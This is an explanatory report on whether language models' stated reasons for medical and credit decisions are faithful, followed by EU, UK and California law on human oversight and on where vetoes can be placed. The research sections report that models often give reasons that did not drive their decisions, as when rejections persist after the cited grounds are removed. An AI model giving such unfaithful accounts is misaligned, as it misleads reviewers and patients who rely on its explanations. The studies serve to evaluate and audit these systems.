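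The percentages also depend on the grader. In Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three automatic graders marked the same 10,276 switched answers and found 74.4, 82.6 and 69.7 per cent of them faithful. The first grader looked for set phrases, so any mention of the hint counted as faithful. The third and strictest was a language model that judged whether the hint had served as a reason. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the twelve models under one grader and seventh under another. If a hospital chose between two models on their published faithfulness scores, the difference in scores might come from the graders rather than the models.

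A more direct test is to remove a stated reason and see whether the decision changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 questions from a medical exam benchmark and had each model name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted one concept at a time and asked again. Only 23.3 per cent of the cited concepts changed the answer when deleted. In a case about a newborn with a cleft palate and a heart defect, deleting the heart defect changed GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the facial features did not.

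The 76.7 per cent of cited concepts that failed the test may still have influenced the answers, because an easy case often contains several clues that point the same way, and the answer can survive the loss of any one. That may explain why cited concepts passed less often for correct answers (21.2 per cent) than for wrong ones (39.8 per cent). Some passes may also be accidental, because an unstable model can change its answer without any deletion. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73 per cent of repeated runs on unaltered questions, so chance alone might account for most of the 28 per cent of deletions that changed its answer. A comparison group of reruns with nothing deleted would separate the effect of deletion from that of instability.

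Other evidence is more favourable. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), seeing a model's explanation helped a second model predict how the first would answer a related question. This was true for every model tested. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming an edit that would change their own decision. However, one style of prompt would mislead reviewers, because it brought the edits closer to human reasoning while making them less faithful.

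These failures also occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports cases from ordinary use where the reasoning text leaves out important parts of the decision. It also cites work in which a model may answer "yes" both when asked if X is greater than Y and when asked if Y is greater than X. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests do not suit language models at all, partly because seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can affect their answers. This sensitivity is a serious problem for any test that edits a question and checks whether the answer changes. It is also a reason not to rely on the explanations, since a decision that changes with irrelevant wording has a cause that no stated reason mentions.

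### Removing the grounds for a rejection

*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tests whole decisions made by matchers, software that compares a patient's record with a clinical trial's requirements and decides whether the patient is eligible. When a matcher rejects a patient, it outputs its reasons. If those reasons drove the decision, the matcher should accept the same patient once they no longer apply.

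Some stated reasons look doubtful even before they are tested. LLMMatch, which matches patients to clinical trials, rejected a ten-year-old boy with symptoms of sleep apnoea, in which breathing stops repeatedly during sleep. It gave his age as the decisive factor because the trial did not explicitly accept children. None of the trial's listed criteria mentioned age.

For each rejection, a language model edits the patient's record just enough to remove all the stated grounds. A second language model discards edits that fail to remove those grounds, create a new obstacle or make no clinical sense. The original matcher then judges the edited record. The flip rate is the share of the remaining edits that turn the rejection into an acceptance.

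| Matcher | Language model | Edits kept | Flip rate | Flip rate after a clinician's audit (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSPM | GPT-4.1 | 417 | 26.6% | 24.1% (17.4 to 29.7) |
| LLMMatch | GPT-4.1 | 464 | 48.9% | 51.4% (39.8 to 67.9) |
| LLMMatch-Pivotal | GPT-4.1 | 807 | 57.7% | 55.8% (44.1 to 66.9) |
| Chain of thought | GPT-5 | 602 | 59.5% | 67.3% (56.3 to 83.7) |
| TrialGPT | GPT-4.1 | 599 | 61.1% | 55.3% (41.4 to 61.4) |
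| Chain of thought | GPT-4.1 | 866 | 65.0% | 72.7% (65.0 to 82.3) |
| VERDICT | GPT-4.1 | 388 | 84.3% | 80.9% (56.0 to 95.0) |

The first six rows are matchers in which a language model makes the decision. Even the best of them rejected the patient again in 35 per cent of cases after an edit had removed every reason it gave. LLMMatch-Pivotal, which adds to LLMMatch an instruction to list the changes that would make the patient eligible, did only a little better than LLMMatch, with a flip rate less than nine percentage points higher.

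The last column adjusts each flip rate for mistakes in the editing, using the share of invalid edits among the flips and the non-flips. A clinician checked 118 of the edited records and judged 93 of them valid, or about 80 per cent. The adjustment barely changes the results for the weakest matchers, but it weakens the case for VERDICT, the study's own system, because the clinician found only 7 of its 15 audited edits valid. VERDICT's interval runs from 56 to 95 per cent and covers the whole interval of the best chain-of-thought matcher. The test therefore does not firmly establish that VERDICT is better than that matcher, and VERDICT's design is a stronger argument for it than this result.

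### Leaving the decision to a logical solver

In VERDICT, a language model turns the trial's requirements into logical and arithmetical conditions and looks up the matching facts in the patient's record. It marks each fact as observed in the record, imputed (filled in by a written policy on missing information) or unresolved. A solver, which is a program that determines whether a set of conditions can all be true at once, then makes the decision.

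In an invented example, a clinical trial has four requirements, and a patient is 62 and has stage IV cancer. Her kidneys filter 52 millilitres of blood a minute. Her record does not mention immunotherapy, and the policy is to assume that she never had any treatment it does not mention.

| Requirement | In the record | Value passed to the solver | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18 or over | 62 | 62 | Observed |
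| Stage IV cancer | Stage IV | Yes | Observed |
| Kidney filtration of at least 60 | 52 | 52 | Observed |
| No earlier immunotherapy | Nothing | None | Imputed |

The solver tries to satisfy all four requirements with these values and fails because the patient's filtration is 52, below the required 60, so she is ineligible. It then looks for the fewest changes to her facts that would satisfy the requirements. Raising her filtration to 60 is enough, so this becomes the pivotal condition, the change that would reverse the decision. The language model then writes this up for the doctor but cannot change the decision.

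The stated reason is faithful because the solver's search found a set of values that meets every requirement and differs from the patient's real values only in her filtration rate. The solver must return "eligible" for that set, since it has already checked each requirement. There is no such guarantee with a language model that decides for itself. It might also cite her kidney function, then reject her again at a filtration rate of 65 because her record doesn't mention immunotherapy, an objection it had not disclosed.

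The guarantee covers only the facts the solver receives. Suppose the 52 came from last year's blood test and this month's result is 68. The solver would apply its rule correctly to an outdated number and reject her, much as the bank's model did with the misread income. The reason would still pass a flip test, because raising the 52 to 65 would turn the rejection into an acceptance. Misreading also helps to explain why VERDICT's flip rate was 84.3 per cent rather than 100. The language model had to reread each edited record in that test, and either the edit or the new reading could go wrong.

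In the study, a separate language model checked VERDICT's translations of 348 criteria from 40 trials and judged 94.3 per cent fully correct. In at least four trials, VERDICT lost part of a numerical range, for example by turning "aged 18 to 65" into "age at least 18". Translation errors changed 10 of 363 decisions in one benchmark. Missing information was a more common problem, accounting for 31 of the 59 decisions in which VERDICT disagreed with that benchmark's labels.

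Choosing how to treat missing information is partly a value trade-off. If the policy counted unmentioned immunotherapy as a reason to exclude people, the invented patient would lose her place partly because of poor notes. According to the study, a wrongly rejected patient may lose her last treatment option without anyone noticing, whereas the staff who screen patients for the trial will usually catch a wrong acceptance. The hospital still has to choose a policy, although VERDICT records which one it applied.

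All the patient records were synthetic, and they were shorter and more consistent than real hospital files. The flip test covered rejections but not acceptances. A clinician who compared rationales without knowing their source preferred VERDICT's to ZSPM's in 13 of 16 cases and called the other three ties. This comparison measured how useful and convincing the rationales were, so it is evidence of their plausibility. According to the study, a formal derivation may look so authoritative that reviewers check the underlying facts less carefully.

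### Inferring values from choices

A clinical trial has written requirements that a solver can apply, but nobody writes down how much weight a doctor or a language model gives to a patient's wishes when they conflict with her safety. Researchers have to infer that weight from the doctor's or model's choices.

Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, built an instrument for this called VALUEPRISM, which consists of 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. Each option has a tag for each of the four principles common in medical ethics: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice (balancing individual and public goods fairly). The tag is +1 if the option promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it is neutral. Language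 models drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 candidates they reviewed. Then 25 physicians chose an option in every case, and 12 language models did so ten times each. Neither group saw the tags.

For each case, the method subtracts the second option's tags from the first's to get four differences, d_A, d_B, d_N and d_J, one for each principle. If p is the probability of choosing the first option, the model is

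log(p / (1 − p)) = w_A × d_A + w_B × d_B + w_N × d_N + w_J × d_J

The left side is the logarithm of the odds. Fitting this logistic model means finding the four weights w that best match the choices in the 50 cases.

One of the dilemmas is whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against his will. Suppose that holding him promotes beneficence and nonmaleficence and violates autonomy and justice, while discharging him promotes autonomy, violates nonmaleficence and is neutral on the rest. The differences (hold minus discharge) are −2 for autonomy, +1 for beneficence, +2 for nonmaleficence and −1 for justice. A doctor with weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, in that order, has log-odds of −1.8 + 0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 = −0.9, or a 29 per cent chance of choosing to hold him. If her weight on autonomy were only 0.2, the log-odds would be +0.5 and the chance 62 per cent. We cannot tell from one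 case which of her four weights produced her choice, but we can narrow them down from 50 cases with different tags.

Chandak and colleagues convert the weights into shares that add up to 100 per cent, using a method that exaggerates the differences between them. Weights of 0.9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become shares of about 72, 16, 7 and 5 per cent, so autonomy has less than twice the weight of beneficence but more than four times the share. The shares are useful for comparing one decision-maker with another, but a share of 40 per cent does not mean that a principle counts four times as much as one with 10 per cent.

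### What the choices revealed

The models rarely changed their answers when given the same case again. The study measures this with entropy, which is 0 if the answers are all the same and 1 if they split evenly between the two options. For 11 of the 12 models, the median entropy across the cases was 0. Among the physicians it was 0.855, which corresponds to a split of 18 to 7. In 24 of the 50 cases, neither option was chosen by more than 70 per cent of the physicians. The models were no less consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most.

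One entropy measures variation among a model's own answers, and the other measures variation among the answers of 25 people. A single physician who answered the same question ten times might be as consistent as a model. A model's consistency matters more because a hospital that uses one model for all its patients applies one set of priorities to everyone, whereas patients who see different doctors encounter different priorities and can seek a second opinion.

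Eight of the 12 models had priorities that would not be unusual for a physician, in that their distance from the physicians' pooled profile was within the range covering 95 per cent of individual physicians. The other four (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Sonar Pro) gave autonomy a share of 6.1 to 12.8 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent in the pooled profile. An earlier version of the paper, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, stressed in its abstract that some models significantly underweight autonomy and that single models fail to reproduce the physicians' spread of opinion. The latest abstract emphasises that the models are diverse and that most fall within the physicians' range. Both versions warn against deploying one model everywhere without checking its values.

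The fact that a model falls within the physicians' range is fairly weak reassurance. Fifty answers give only a rough estimate of one person's priorities, and this imprecision widens the range. For 14 of the 25 physicians, the statistical test could not distinguish the four weights from equal ones. The physicians were also US volunteers, mostly recruited through academic medical centres.

The tags are another weak point. When eight physicians retagged the cases, pairs of them agreed on only 59 per cent of the tags, though most disagreements were over whether a principle was involved at all, not over its direction. With the new tags, the models ranked in much the same order by distance from the physicians, but only 6 of the 12 kept the same top principle, and only 2 kept the same ranking of all four. VALUEPRISM is therefore better at identifying a model with unusual priorities than at naming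 the principle a model values most.

The models' written advice would not have revealed their priorities. On average, it mentioned 86 per cent of the principles at stake, with both options counted equally, so a reader would see autonomy and safety discussed in most answers whichever one prevailed. Changing the cases was more informative. In a test of three models, reversing the values in the value-laden sentences changed 23 per cent of decisions, compared with fewer than 9 per cent when those sentences were only reworded and 3 per cent when the original text was rerun. The models responded to the values in a case, but most decisions stayed the same after the reversal. Other considerations may have outweighed the reversed values, so an unchanged decision does not prove that the model ignored those values.

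### A case with a reference to compare against

Diabetes care involves a narrower trade-off, between blood sugar that is too low and too high. A formula called the Glycemia Risk Index already reflects clinicians' priorities in this trade-off. *The Evolving Landscape of Continuous Glucose Monitoring Metrics in Type 1 Diabetes* reports that 330 experienced clinicians ranked two-week glucose recordings from 225 adults by quality. Researchers then fitted the formula to predict those rankings from standard measurements.

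Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026), in *What do LLMs value?*, had five commercial language models compare pairs of synthetic patients with type 1 diabetes and built a ranking from each model's choices. The newer models' rankings were closer than the older models' to an index that summarises clinicians' opinions. But when the researchers altered the patient profiles, they found cases in which the models weighed mildly low and mildly high blood sugar differently from the index. This difference matters to patients, and the high average agreement had hidden it. The index has limits too, since it is based on opinion and its ability to predict long-term complications has not yet been shown.

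### What a record of values should contain

The loan record held one kind of value information, the costs that the head of credit risk had approved. The glucose study shows why a hospital or bank also needs the weights that its system applies in practice. Suppose a hospital has approved a biopsy threshold of 10 per cent and uses a language model to advise on individual men. An analyst sorts past cases by their risk of cancer and finds the level at which the model starts to recommend a biopsy more often than not. She does the same for the doctors' final decisions. The rule from the first section turns each threshold into a weight:

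| Source of the weight | Threshold | One missed cancer counts as |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the hospital's clinical committee | 0.10 | 9 needless biopsies |
| Inferred from the model's recommendations | 0.20 | 4 needless biopsies |
| Inferred from the doctors' final decisions | 0.125 | 7 needless biopsies |

Together, the three rows show that the model recommends too few biopsies by the hospital's own standard and that the doctors correct part of the shortfall. If the hospital had only the first row, it would believe that its policy was in force, and without that row it would have no standard for judging the other two.

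The gap between the first two rows may come from a factual error. If the model underestimates every man's risk by half, it will treat a true risk of 20 per cent as 10 per cent, but may still be applying the approved weight exactly. The hospital should therefore also have the model estimate the risks, and compare those estimates with later outcomes, before concluding that the model has the wrong values.

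The approved row is harder to fill for broader principles such as autonomy, because medical ethics sets no official ranking. In *The Human Values Project*, Kohane (2025) calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from professionals and lay people, which could at least show how much their priorities vary. The inferred rows for such principles should include the tags and the margin of error, given how much the rankings changed when other physicians did the tagging. They also need a date and a model version, because Chandak and colleagues regard their profiles as specific to the versions they tested. A hospital would therefore have to measure again after every update.

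## What does the law require of the record and the reviewer?

The EU's 2024 AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, requires logs and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, but it does not require a hospital or bank to record the weights its system applies in practice. Data protection law adds separate rules for fully automated decisions, and sector rules also cover matters such as insurers' medical reviews, credit notices and the use of AI in courts.

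The AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system or have it developed under their own name, and deployers, who use it. A hospital that buys a cancer model is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own scoring model is both a provider and a deployer.

### Which systems the AI Act covers, and from when

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act in two ways. It can have one of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. It can also be a product covered by a law listed in Annex I, such as the EU's medical device regulation, or a safety component of such a product, if an outside body must assess the product. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

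| System | Route | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Helping a judge to assess facts and apply the law | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Deciding who is eligible for a public healthcare service | Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Diagnosis or treatment advice, as a medical device that needs outside assessment | Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

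Medical AI systems therefore fall under two different dates. The biopsy model would normally count as a medical device, so its date is August 2028. A system that decides who may have a screening test falls under the earlier date. The European Commission gives the example of software that only identifies people in need of preventive care. Such software stays outside this Annex III category as long as nobody uses its output to prioritise or exclude people. If the software flags 500 men and a clinic has only 200 appointments, the clinic has to prioritise, and using the software's scores to do so brings the software into the category.

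According to Mondaq's *High-risk AI in financial services*, the Commission's guidelines treat a whole system as high-risk if any of its intended functions is high-risk. A bank therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules by describing its language model as a tool for writing summaries if the system also assesses loan applicants.

If a system is already on the market or in service before the date that applies to it, the Act covers its operators only once they significantly change its design. Public authorities must still make their high-risk systems comply by 2 August 2030, but private firms have no such deadline. The bank's scoring model 4.2 was in service in October 2026, so the bank could run it indefinitely without meeting the logging and oversight rules, unless it significantly changed the design. That gives the bank a reason to keep an old model after a better one becomes available.

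The European Commission may also narrow the AI Act's requirements for medical devices before they take effect. The European Union's amending regulation requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where device law already gives equal protection, and to limit the Act's requirements there. The articles it may limit include those on logging and oversight by design, but not Article 26, which contains the hospital's own duties.

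### What the logs are for

The European Commission's *Article 12*, the Act's rule on record-keeping, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life. The events must be relevant to three purposes, none of which is explaining one person's outcome: spotting risks and major changes, following the product's performance after sale, and monitoring its operation.

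The Act specifies the log's contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. That log must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for loan decisions, so the bank in the earlier example might satisfy Article 12 with timestamps, model versions and error reports, and leave out the threshold, L. Moreau's name and what she saw on her screen.

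Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 19, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, sets out the provider's duty, and the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's. Financial institutions must keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires them to keep.

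Six months is a short time to keep logs for checking whether reviewers do any good. The loan in the example runs for 36 months, and many borrowers who default will do so after the first six. If a lender deleted its logs at the minimum age, by the time those borrowers defaulted it could no longer see which of their loans the system had recommended refusing, so it could not work out the catch rate or the false-override rate. A regulator could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of a credit model, and the wording supports that argument, but the firm makes the first judgement about how long is suitable.

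### What the Act requires of the reviewer

The European Commission's *Article 14* places the main duty on the provider, who must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

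None of this requires anyone to review each case. Depending on the risks and the provider's instructions, a deployer could have an officer approve every refusal or only monitor a system that refuses people by itself. Biometric identification is again the exception, because two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it (with some exemptions for police and border authorities).

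Article 14 is worded loosely enough that the bank in the loan example could have checked off every item and Moreau would still have missed the misread income. She had the power to approve the loan, and the bank could easily have trained her and warned her about automation bias. The best legal argument against the bank relies on the word "effectively". The screen hides the scanned form behind a link, which makes a wrong input hard to notice, so a regulator could find that the design itself doesn't meet that requirement.

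Critics doubt that the Act is precise enough for such arguments. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) object that it lacks measurable criteria for fairness. They also point out that human oversight works only if people can oversee algorithms, which studies give reason to doubt. They worked partly from the 2021 proposal, so their complaints about particular phrases may be out of date. In *AI’s human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody specifies how companies are to carry out oversight or how authorities are to enforce it. She is right about companies but goes too far on enforcement, because a deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. It is hard for an authority to show a breach, however, when the duty sets no numerical standard.

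Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers to declare how accurate a high-risk system is and which measures they used. The Act has no equivalent requirement for the accuracy of the decisions that the system and its reviewer reach together.

### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision seriously affects them. The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*.

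The right covers only the uses listed in Annex III. A person refused a loan has it, and so would a defendant whose judge used a listed system. A patient whose doctor decided against a biopsy because of a medical device's score does not have it, although he may have rights under medical law.

The European Commission's *Article 86* places the right to an explanation in Chapter IX of the Act. The 2026 postponement affects only part of Chapter III, so the right has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in their case also starts then. A borrower who asks for an explanation today can expect a dispute over whether the right covers any systems yet.

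Article 86 applies even when a person has reviewed the output and made the decision, while a similar right in the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, usually does not. An opinion piece published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and society, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because the GDPR right already exists. That argument is fair for decisions that a machine takes alone.

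### When a score counts as the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, that a law authorises, or to which the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, put her side and contest the outcome. (Police and criminal courts come under a separate directive with a similar rule.)

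The word "solely" lets a company argue that someone else made the decision. A German credit agency argued this in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), after it had calculated a woman's score and passed it to a lender, which refused her a loan. The agency said it had only supplied a number. The EU Court of Justice rejected this argument in December 2023. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases.

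The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender's step counted as the decision, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from the agency, which knew how it had produced the score, and the lender could not have given her one because it did not know. The ruling closes that gap, but it does not specify how often a lender must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it.

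In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet that standard, but it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interest in an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

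This is close to the test that the auditor ran on the refused loan. If the decision counted as automated and the bank had to say which changes would have mattered, it would report that a much longer credit history would not have changed the refusal, but a monthly income of 2,510 would have reversed it. The applicant would see that 2,510 is what she earns. Moreau's explanation, "short credit history", would not have helped her, and it would also fail the Court's standard because it does not describe what was done with her data.

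### The British rules

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. Organisations may now let a machine decide alone in most cases if they inform people about the decision, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the outcome.

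Stricter rules still apply to automated decisions that rely even partly on medical records, because these are special category data, the legal term for particularly sensitive information. The organisation needs either the patient's explicit consent or both a substantial public interest and either a contract or legal authority. A British bank can therefore automate refusals far more freely than a British hospital can automate treatment decisions.

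Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, interprets this phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (March 2026). The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, consider the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. She should review every decision, because spot checks leave the unchecked ones with no human involvement. She must also act before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as involvement. The organisation should keep a record of how the human took part.

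Moreau's review may well fail these criteria. She had authority and acted before the letter went out, but a 41-second review without opening the form is poor evidence that she considered the relevant data. If the ICO treated the refusal as solely automated, the bank would owe the applicant all four safeguards, including a new review by a person. The criteria could still change, because the guidance is a consultation draft, which the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) describes as preparation for a statutory code of practice.

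### California's definition

California's privacy regulator defines human involvement in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which businesses must follow for significant decisions from January 2027. The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

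An earlier draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" a human decision, which would have included many systems with a genuine human reviewer. The final version does not cover those systems.

California's definition is more exact than the British one because it is in the binding text, but it covers few of the decisions discussed here. The state's privacy law largely exempts data that medical privacy law or federal financial privacy law already covers, and it applies to businesses, not courts.

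### The incentive to add a reviewer

In all three places, adding a person to the process can remove duties. In the EU, it takes the decision outside Article 22. In the UK, it removes the four safeguards. In California, it removes the duties to notify people and let them opt out.

A company can therefore save a lot of money by using the quickest review that qualifies. If a bank refuses 100,000 applications a year, reviewing them at 41 seconds each takes about 1,140 hours, which is less than one officer's working year. At ten minutes each, it takes about 16,700 hours, or the work of roughly ten officers. If both kinds of review count as human involvement, the longer one costs the bank nearly fifteen times as much in wages and gives it no legal advantage.

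Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) relayed the ICO's warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its outputs. The second condition is needed because agreement alone does not show whether reviewers are catching errors. Officers who overturn 3 refusals in 1,000 may have caught every error made by a very good model, or at most 3 per cent of the errors if the model was wrong 100 times. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) still reports that meaningful human involvement is implemented inconsistently.

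*SCHUFA* addresses the incentive differently, by focusing on the score that determined the result rather than the person at the end of the process. The AI Act mostly avoids creating the incentive. Providers can exempt a listed system that performs only a narrow or preparatory task, unless it profiles people. Credit scoring is profiling, so a bank's scoring model remains high-risk even if the bank adds a reviewer.

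British public law also imposes a duty to make reasonable inquiries before a decision, which a signature cannot remove. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, the House of Lords ruled against an education secretary who had overruled a local council's plans for its schools. Lord Diplock said the court had to decide whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. *Judicial Review of Public Data Gaps* treats this "duty of inquiry" as part of the ordinary review of whether an official acted rationally.

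The duty to make proper inquiry ought to apply to an official who signs an AI recommendation, since it falls on the person with the power to decide, whatever advice she received. For example, a health service official might refuse to fund a drug because an AI system recommended refusal. If the system relied on last year's blood test and she never opened the file containing this month's, a court could quash the refusal because she had not made proper inquiry. The court would not have to decide whether the refusal was "solely automated".

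The duty is limited. Courts generally let the official decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought the inquiries sufficient. An official might argue that it was reasonable to rely on a well-tested system, and in a routine case she might be right. The duty binds public bodies but not banks, and defendants challenge a judge's decision by appeal rather than by invoking this duty.

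### The tests side by side

The table's entry for the EU's GDPR uses guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, because Article 22 does not define human involvement.

| Rule | Competence | Authority | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Necessary competence and training | Can disregard, override or reverse the output | Can interpret the output and knows the system's limits | Oversight while the system is in use |
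| EU GDPR | Competent to change the decision | Can change the decision | All relevant data | Not specified |
| UK GDPR (ICO draft) | Trained to understand logic, limits and risks | Discretion to alter the decision | Data and factors behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect |
| California | Can interpret and use the output | Can make or change the decision | Output and other relevant information | Not specified |
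| *Tameside* duty | Not specified | Already holds the legal power | Reasonable steps to obtain what is relevant | Not specified |

The rules are largely consistent in requiring that reviewers have authority, which an organisation can grant with one sentence in a job description. They do least to ensure that reviewers have enough time. The ICO sets the latest point at which a review can take place, but no rule in the table sets a minimum review length or a maximum number of cases per day. The AI Act's "necessary support" could include enough time if a regulator interpreted it that way.

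None of these rules requires an organisation to prove that its reviewers catch errors. California's definition and Article 26 of the AI Act require a suitable reviewer, and California also requires that reviewer to analyse the case. The AI Act's design rule goes further by requiring the provider to show before sale that people can oversee the system effectively, but this evidence concerns the product and not its later use. Data protection law in the EU and the UK requires organisations to be able to demonstrate compliance, so a bank that relies on human involvement has to show that the involvement was real. Under *Tameside*, a court examines the inquiry behind one decision after someone has challenged it.

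The ICO's draft comes closest to a test of results, because the review should have an "actual impact on the outcome". But even this test doesn't distinguish good reviewers from bad ones. The reviewer in the first section affected 85 outcomes by correcting 40 errors and introducing 45, and she could satisfy every row of the table.

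## Where can a veto be placed, and what does the reviewer need?

The law describes what makes a reviewer suitable but mostly lets hospitals, banks and courts choose when the reviewer steps in. They can place a veto at five points. People can approve the weights and threshold before anyone uses the system, judge a case before seeing any output, approve an output before it takes effect, reverse a decision on appeal, or suspend the whole system. Some errors that are easy to catch at one point are almost impossible to catch at another.

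### Approving the weights and the threshold

The United States ranks people waiting for a donated lung with a points formula whose value judgements are public. A patient's chance of surviving a year on the waiting list and expected survival after a transplant each account for 25 per cent of the available points, according to *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the transplant system. OPTN (2020), a report by the national transplant network, describes an exercise in which people compared such goals in pairs. According to Valapour, policymakers also asked for an analysis of how different weights would affect patients, and the formula's design lets them adjust each weight later.

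A committee working at this stage can question the values themselves. The bank's committee could ask whether costs of 500 and 5,000 are right, since they leave out the harm to an applicant who would have repaid. It cannot catch the misread income, because nobody has applied yet.

Most disputes about values belong at the stage where policy is set. Suppose a hospital committee has approved a 10 per cent risk threshold for biopsies, but one doctor prefers 20 per cent and overrides the system whenever a patient's risk falls between the two. Two men with the same 14 per cent risk and the same wishes then get different treatment depending on who is on duty. If the doctor instead persuades the committee to change the threshold, the change applies to every patient. She still needs a veto over single cases, to account for facts the model missed and for the patient's wishes. Letting a man refuse a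 biopsy he dreads is consistent with equal treatment, as long as every patient can do the same.

Kidney transplants show how quickly exceptions can spread. US policy ranks the patients who match each donated organ, but the organisations that place organs sometimes skip people on the list. HRSA's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* explains that this generally breaks the network's policies and costs the skipped patients their chance of that organ. *Out-of-sequence placement of deceased donor kidneys is exacerbating inequities* found that such placements rose from 340 kidneys in 2020 (2.3 per cent) to 2,931 in 2023 (15.8 per cent). The total for 2024 was 4,595, or 22.6 per cent, according to ConsultantLive's *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*

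Hooper Lundy's *Health Equity*, a law firm's summary of a study in JAMA Internal Medicine, reports that exceptions to the kidney list were not distributed equitably. It also reports that the proportion of discarded kidneys rose over the same period, although the usual argument for skipping the list is that it saves kidneys from going to waste. Many of the staff involved may have been solving practical problems, so the figures do not measure disagreement about values, but they do show that exceptions can add up to a different policy that nobody approved. When HRSA found a rise in skipping that coincided with the new lung formula, the network's board considered changing the lung policy. Becker's Hospital Review's *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* reports that a federal dashboard now counts the exceptions. A hospital could count its doctors' overrides in the same way to learn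 when to review its threshold.

### The four later veto points

A judge who sees a high risk score first tends to notice the evidence that fits it, an effect known as anchoring. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, discuss a remedy in which the reviewer makes up her mind before she sees the output. Any disagreement then marks a case that deserves more time. The method is slow, because she has to decide every case unaided, and it cannot expose an error that she shares with the system, such as one in a criminal record that both relied on. (The next section covers a trial of this arrangement with doctors.)

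Most people picture a veto as approval before an output takes effect. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes such a veto in g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but must not give them a diagnosis or treatment plan. It writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient. A doctor reads and edits both, then either sends the message or arranges a follow-up consultation. In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, this review took doctors about 40 per cent less time than complete text consultations had taken in an earlier study.

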